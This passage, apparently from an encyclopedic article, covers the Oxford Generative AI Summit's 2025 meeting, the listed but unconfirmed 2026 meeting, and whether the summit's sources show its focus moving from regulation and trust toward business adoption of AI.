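Most of this information comes from announcements, but the meeting did go ahead. Ditchley (2025), a foundation near Oxford that hosts policy discussions, reported in November that its director, James Arroyo, had talked on stage with William Tunstall-Pedoe, the founder of Unlikely AI, about the ethical design of products. It also linked to a recording. Talan had announced an hour-long panel on privacy and data protection for the second afternoon, with its own Camilla Winlo among the speakers. The German chemical company BASF also planned to attend. *Oxford Generative AI Summit 2025*, a page in the careers section of BASF's website, lists a contact who works on attracting staff.

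### The 2026 meeting

Allai.events listed the next summit for 15 and 16 October 2026, again in the Digital Hub, with more than 250 people. The listing named past speakers but none for 2026. No report, recording or participant's account has turned up to confirm that the meeting took place or show what was discussed. That does not mean the organisers cancelled it, since Ditchley's note on the 2025 meeting appeared more than three weeks after the event, and Magid took over three months to post his article on the 2024 one.

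The University of Oxford ran a short course called *The Oxford AI Summit 2026* on 4 and 5 September. Despite the very similar name, it had no evident connection with OxGen AI. The course, then in its third year, taught non-programmers to build applications with AI and charged £650.

### From regulation to business use?

The sources suggest that the summit's focus shifted from worries about society to business. Bereskin wrote about trust and false images in 2023, and Magid wrote about regulation in 2024. In 2025 OxGen AI put adoption first, and the 2026 listing was aimed at senior decision-makers bringing AI into their organisations and at founders looking for partners and investors.

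Much of that pattern could come from who happened to write about the summit. Magid sat on the regulation panel, so he wrote about regulation, and a marketing executive might have described the event differently. OxGen AI's 2025 release was partly an advertisement to companies, but that year's programme still had a data protection panel and a minister among its announced speakers. BASF's announcement of the 2025 meeting also used much the same standard description of the summit as Truepic had in 2023.

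Companies were also involved early. Cristina Lawrence of the marketing agency Razorfish said in the 2025 release that her company was leading conversations at the summit "for the third consecutive year", which would date its involvement to 2023. Truepic, another company, advertised the first meeting to its readers.

The summit probably presented itself as more focused on business in 2026 than in 2024, though the 2026 wording comes from a third-party website and may not be the organisers' own. This would be a natural change, since far more companies were using the technology by then and had practical questions about it. Determining whether the sessions changed too would require each year's full programme and a count of the sessions on risk, regulation and business use. No panel titles survive from 2023, so changes since that year can't be measured.
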